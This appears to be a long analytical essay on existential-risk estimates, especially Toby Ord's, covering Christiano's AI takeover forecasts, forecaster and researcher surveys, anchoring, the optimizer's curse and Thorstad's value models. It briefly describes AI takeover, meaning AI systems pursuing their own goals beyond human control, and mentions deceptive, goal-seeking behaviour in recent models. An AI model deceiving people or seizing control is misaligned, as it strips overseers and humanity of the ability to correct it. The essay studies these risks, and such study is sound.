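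Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks only for himself. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world so firmly that no person could stop them. He thinks a takeover could well kill many people, and that it would end human self-determination even if it didn't. This is very close to what Ord means by losing control of the future.

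A few days later, in Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, whereas Ord gave 10% for a whole century. Christiano saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down, and thought no current approach had better than even odds of keeping it under control. He also feared that companies would find it very hard to stop halfway, because their security is so weak that thieves or a rival state could steal a model while its makers paused to check it, and then race ahead.

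Christiano said that without such a slowdown the risk of takeover would be "significantly more" than 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, dividing that figure by one third gives a risk of more than 30% once superintelligence exists. Ord's comparable figure is 20%, so the two disagree far more about when such AI will arrive than about how dangerous it would be. Fodor's comparable figure is 0.1%, so he disagrees with both of them about the danger.

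### Forecasters and AI researchers

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get people with opposing views to persuade each other. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The two groups still disagreed widely at the end. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

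Both figures look much lower than Ord's partly because they cover only extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. If he is right, the experts' 3% would correspond to a takeover risk of about 12%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 1.5%. That would put the experts close to Ord and the superforecasters close to Garfinkel.

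By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that result and three language-model tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the participants who did well held no particular view about existential risk. These results are a good reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress, but they provide little evidence about whether fast progress would be dangerous.

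Surveys of AI researchers fall between the camps, and the results depend on the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median was about 5%, much as it had been in 2016. The newest large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), asked researchers what worried them most. Of those who answered, only 3% named existential risk, well behind malicious use and misinformation. The paper presents this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives, and criticises surveys that ask for probabilities for hiding how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. But the two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which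 is already here. The responses also date from mid-2024, so they are now more than two years old.

### Where the camps part

One disagreement is about whether AGI is coming, and recent events have weakened the sceptics' case. In reply to Fodor, Shah predicted in 2020 that deep learning would work within five years in areas with no clear measure of success, and by March 2023 he could point to ChatGPT. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano changed his mind partly because of hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. AI solved several famous open problems in 2026. This progress makes it hard to maintain that deep learning cannot generalise or reason, and there is no sign of the brain copies that Fodor expected to come first. In an older survey cited by O'Donovan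 and colleagues, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, a view that now also needs new arguments.

Yet this does little to defend Ord's estimate against Fodor's criticism. Fodor had already given AGI a 50% chance, so raising that to certainty only doubles his total, to 1 in 1,000.

The pace of progress affects other people's estimates more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the forecasts of a panel questioned in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. These figures are not directly comparable with Ord's, because most disasters on that scale would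 not be existential in his sense, and the panel's question did not cover a takeover without mass deaths. But they show how much fast progress can raise the estimate of someone who thinks it leaves society less time to adapt.

The camps also disagree about whether AI would seek power and keep it. The goal-seeking and deceptive behaviour that Ord has described in recent models counts against Fodor's 10% estimate for motive. If that step rose to 50% and AGI were certain, Fodor's total would be 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 in 200. That is still a twentieth of Ord's estimate, because Fodor also doubts that AI could take power or would keep it. Mathematical results do little to settle either question.

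Finally, they disagree about whether people would act in time to prevent a catastrophe. Shah expected many people with different concerns to take part in important decisions about AI and to be quite cautious as a group. He also thought governments would see extinction as worse than losing a race. A critic replied that most of the harm from extinction would fall on other countries and on future generations, so no government has enough reason of its own to prevent it. The experts on the 2026 panel were similarly divided, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals'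 access to two of Anthropic's models, but the company had already released them.

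## How the figures have been used, and whether they can bear it

When Ord's table appeared, readers had few other estimates to compare it with. In April 2020, a month after the book came out, Aird published his *Database of existential risk estimates*, which gathered every estimate he could find. He had noticed that people kept citing an informal 2008 survey of researchers, which seems to have had only 13 participants, and he believed the survey had influenced his own change of career. He expected people to rely on Ord's estimates in the same way, perhaps for another dozen years.

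Academics have cited both Ord's overall estimate and his comparison of individual risks. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, gives Ord's 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the next century as his first example of a high estimate. He then cites the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance of a collapse of civilisation by 2100 and a 2008 survey's median of 19% for human extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, singles out the book for comparing how likely the various risks are. Ord ranked AI as the most likely cause of existential catastrophe, above asteroids and nuclear war.

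Politicians have borrowed the book's language as well as its numbers. Ord mentioned in his 2024 lecture that a British Prime Minister had quoted *The Precipice* at the United Nations. The speech was Boris Johnson's *PM speech at the UN General Assembly* (2021), which compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old and took from Ord the line that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". Johnson was asking countries to cut their emissions before the Glasgow climate summit. He gave none of Ord's probabilities and mentioned AI only as a way to produce more food.

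Ord's 1 in 6 estimate appears in policy work. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre, repeated it in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* and named AI and pandemics as the most likely causes. In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an Australian assistant minister, used it in a lecture on the economics of human extinction in which he called for stronger limits on AI. According to AAP's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*, Leigh defined extinction as the loss of the whole species, then said that Ord put the odds of "such a catastrophe" at one in six. But Ord's figure also covers collapses and dystopias that leave people alive, so his probability of extinction must be lower.

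Ord presented some of his ideas to government himself. He co-wrote *Future proof* (2021), a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, and the Future of Humanity Institute announced that the UN's 2020 Human Development Report included a seven-page piece by him.

Other official interest followed the book, but not clearly because of it. A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, which the American research organisation RAND published as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). Its six threats include AI and asteroids, as Ord's list does, but the 2008 survey had already compared AI with wars and pandemics. Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety came a year after the release of ChatGPT and a few months after prominent AI scientists had warned of extinction, and these events could easily explain the summit without Ord's work.

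### Anchoring

Aird worried that people would anchor on the few figures they had seen, and that later estimates would then echo earlier ones but appear to support them independently. He hoped a large collection would pull readers toward many different figures at once. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020) found that researchers in the field often kept citing poorly made estimates when more robust ones existed.

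The format of such questions can greatly change the answers. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which college graduates gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 5%. The researchers then asked again in a different format. They gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

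At least one of the two formats must have badly distorted people's answers, and possibly both did, since the examples were also an anchor. But the respondents were members of the public answering an unfamiliar question, so the survey doesn't show that Ord's 10% moved specialists' estimates towards it. Those estimates still range from well under 1% to over 70%, which makes a strong effect from any one number unlikely. A weaker effect would be difficult to detect, because almost everyone who gives an estimate has already seen someone else's.

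### As a guide to policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give such figures no weight. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a trusted theory or a record of good forecasts, and that all three are missing for existential risk from AI.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. People have proposed reference classes for AI too, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

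Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. They can also estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to predict when AGI will arrive from the amount of computation in a human brain. That calculation rests on much shakier assumptions, and it doesn't address whether people could control AGI.

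The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's record, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and the usual scoring methods barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better on one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion on another.

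That example is more relevant to whether a risk is 1% or one in a million than to Ord's 10%. If the true risk were 10%, 30 comparable cases would all pass without a catastrophe only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042), so a fairly short record would be enough to cast doubt on the figure. Ord's estimate can't be tested this way because there are no comparable cases to count.

Some researchers think it is still worth looking for reference classes. Freitas-Groff (2023) collected sets of past events that a catastrophe from AGI might plausibly belong to, used them to estimate starting probabilities, and encouraged readers to adjust the results by intuition. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, even for car insurance, so they disagree with him about how loose a comparison can be before it stops being informative. For AI, the estimate seems to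 depend mostly on which comparison is chosen.

Their other argument, about legitimacy, is that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's opinion is not enough. They consider this especially important when the burdens are heavy and fall unevenly, as they would if a government stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. They do not object to the use of forecasts in research or by private companies.

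The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway. Suppose a rule would cut the chance of human extinction from AI by a tenth. With about 8 billion people alive, the rule would prevent 8 million expected deaths if the chance without it is 1%, and 800 if it is one in a million. A minister who rejects the rule as too expensive is treating the risk as small, even if nobody writes down a number. Aird similarly thinks that words such as "plausible" are probably a much worse guide to decisions than rough estimates.

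The reply is right that governments can't avoid judging the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that governments must prioritise. But that doesn't make 1 in 10 a good judgement, and many decisions don't need one that precise. At the 0.38% the median superforecaster gave for extinction, the same rule would still prevent about 3 million expected deaths, so Ord and a typical superforecaster could both support it if it were cheap. They are more likely to disagree about something as costly as a moratorium on superintelligence. The size of the number matters most for that kind of decision, and a minister who could offer the public only Ord's number would have a weak case.

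### As a ranking

Suppose a researcher estimates the probabilities of two threats. The first has a true probability of 0.25%, but the researcher puts it at 2%. The second has a true probability of 1%, and the researcher puts it at 1.1%. The first threat now tops the list, although the second is four times as likely. This is the optimizer's curse, and the threats with the most uncertain estimates are the most likely to reach the top by mistake. Experienced bidders at auctions allow for the same effect by offering less than they think an item is worth, because winning suggests they overvalued it.

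In June 2026 titotal simulated what this could do to a ranking of existential risks. The model works as follows:

1. It draws the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law, a distribution in which small values are common and large ones rare. The lowest possible value is one in ten million, and each tenfold step up in danger makes threats ten times rarer.
2. It multiplies each true probability by a random error. About two thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction.
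3. It picks the threat with the highest estimate and compares that estimate with the truth.

Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was more than 50,000-fold. A threat that looked like a 1 in 100 danger was typically closer to 1 in a million. With 10 threats, about as many as Ord lists, the median overestimate was still around 1,000-fold. When a commenter objected to the assumptions, titotal tried smaller errors and a distribution in which dangerous threats were less rare, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

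In another version, the estimates for half of the threats had errors of about a factor of 10, and the rest had errors of about a factor of 100. The top threat in the more uncertain group looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat in the other, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord puts AI at 100 times the risk of nuclear war, but titotal suggests that he could still rank nuclear war first without contradicting himself if he thought the AI estimate was much less certain. This comparison overstates the certainty of the nuclear estimate, because Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war also comes mostly from judgement.

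The weakest assumption, as titotal acknowledges, is the power law. The sizes of events of a single kind, such as earthquakes, wars or terrorist attacks, roughly follow one. But the model depends on a power law holding across different kinds of threat, such as asteroids and AI, and nobody has data on that. The model also treats errors as independent, but somebody who is too gloomy about one threat may be too gloomy about all of them, which would disturb the ranking less. It usually puts a different threat first each time it runs, while real rankings keep putting AI, pandemics and nuclear war near the top. titotal's explanation for that consistency is that the people who make the rankings influence one another.

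A bigger difficulty is that the model's assumptions nearly rule out Ord's AI figure of 10% before the simulation starts. Under its power law, only one threat in a million has a true probability of 10% or more. Among 100 threats, the chance that even one is that dangerous is about 1 in 10,000.

The size of the correction can be worked out directly. Let *s* be the typical error, as a factor, and let α be the exponent of the power law, which sets how quickly threats thin out as they get more dangerous. Leaving aside the model's floor and the ceiling of 100% on any probability, Bayes' rule gives

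median true risk = estimate ÷ *s*^((α − 1) ln *s*)

For an estimate of 10%, this comes to:

| How common are more dangerous threats? | Typical error: factor of 3 | Typical error: factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| As common at every tenfold step (α = 1) | 10% | 10% |
| About a third as common at each step (α = 1.5) | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| A tenth as common at each step (α = 2) | 3% | 0.05% |

The formula does not include the number of threats. A longer list makes a wild estimate at the top more likely, but the right correction to a given estimate, such as 10%, depends only on how common such dangers are and how large the errors tend to be. The objection from the optimizer's curse therefore depends on the case for a sceptical prior. Thorstad would start near the bottom row and Ord near the top one, and a simulation cannot show which starting point is right.

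It still gives some reason to doubt Ord's figures. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, cuts its estimate of the benefits of deworming by a factor of about 8 because so much depends on a single trial. Ord has no trials to draw on, and titotal found no published estimate of existential risk that made a similar adjustment. Even if the errors were only a factor of 3, roughly what Ord's caption allows, the adjustment in the bottom row would lower his 10% estimate for AI to 3%, about the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics.

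### As a case for priority

It seems obvious that a higher risk makes a stronger case for working to reduce it. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this can be wrong, using a model that he credits to Ord himself and to Thomas Adamczewski. In the model every century is worth the same amount, *v*, the risk of extinction is the same in every century, *r*, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

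*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century goes up by *fr*. Survival is worth this century plus everything expected after it, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

If the risk is the same every century, halving this century's risk adds the same amount to humanity's expected future whether the risk is high or low. At Ord's 1 in 6, halving it adds 1 in 12 to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 6 centuries, so the gain is half a century. At 1 in 1,000, halving it adds only 1 in 2,000, but survival is worth 1,000 centuries, so the gain is also half a century. A higher risk means there is more to prevent now, but it also means that humanity will probably not last as long afterwards.

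Under other assumptions, a higher risk estimate can make work to reduce that risk less valuable. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth a twentieth of a century's value when the risk is 20%, and half a century's value when it is 2%. The same pattern holds if later centuries are more valuable. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20%, and almost 50,000 times when it is 0.2%.

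Reducing existential risk is important even in the simplest version of the model, where cutting this century's risk by a hundredth of its size is worth a year of all human life. Thorstad disputes the claim that it is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty. On this model, a project that cut the risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth a trillionth of a century of all human life, and lifting a few people out of poverty might do more good.

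Ord doesn't think the risk will stay constant. He thinks people can leave the Precipice behind and reach what he calls *existential security*, a state in which the risk is low and stays low. He expects the norms, treaties and institutions this requires to take decades. Thorstad calls the general idea the *time of perils*, after the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a much lower level *q*, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

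*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

The first part is never more than *fv*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be very large. If the risk per century stays at Ord's 1 in 6 for three centuries and then drops to 1 in 10,000, his figure for all natural risks together, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 116 centuries, over a thousand times what it was worth under constant risk.

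Both assumptions have to hold. The figure falls from 116 centuries to about 1.2 if the later risk is 1% a century, and to about 5 if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

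The formula also implies that a high estimate helps Ord's case only if the danger passes soon enough. The factor *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) is largest when *r* is 1/*N*. If the danger lasts three centuries, raising the risk strengthens the case until it reaches 1 in 3 per century, but if the danger lasts 20 centuries, raising the risk beyond 1 in 20 weakens the case. Ord's high figure of 1 in 6 is therefore an argument for priority only if the danger passes within about six centuries.

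Thorstad doubts that the period of high risk will end so soon or so completely. Ord appeals to humanity's growing wisdom, including virtues such as unity and patience, but Thorstad finds little in the book about why these should grow or how far they would reduce the risk. A world government would have only 20 times as many people to protect as the government of a country with 5% of the world's population, while the risk would have to fall by a factor of more than 1,600 to go from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord attributes very little of the risk to natural causes.

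Defenders of the time of perils hypothesis answer that permanently high risk is also a bold assumption. Humanity's long survival suggests that the risk was low until recently, so if it is high now, something has changed, and it could change back. A person's risk of death, similarly, often rises sharply during an infection and falls on recovery. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes constant risk by default, but it gives no reason to expect the risk to fall as low as 1 in 10,000, and new technology could just as well keep pushing it back up.

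In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. That is a large omission for Ord's table, because AI is also the biggest risk in it. If people built such a system and kept control of it, the time of perils could be short, and surviving the arrival of AI would be worth far more than it is under the constant-risk model. But giving one authority so much power could also lead to an inescapable dystopia, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.
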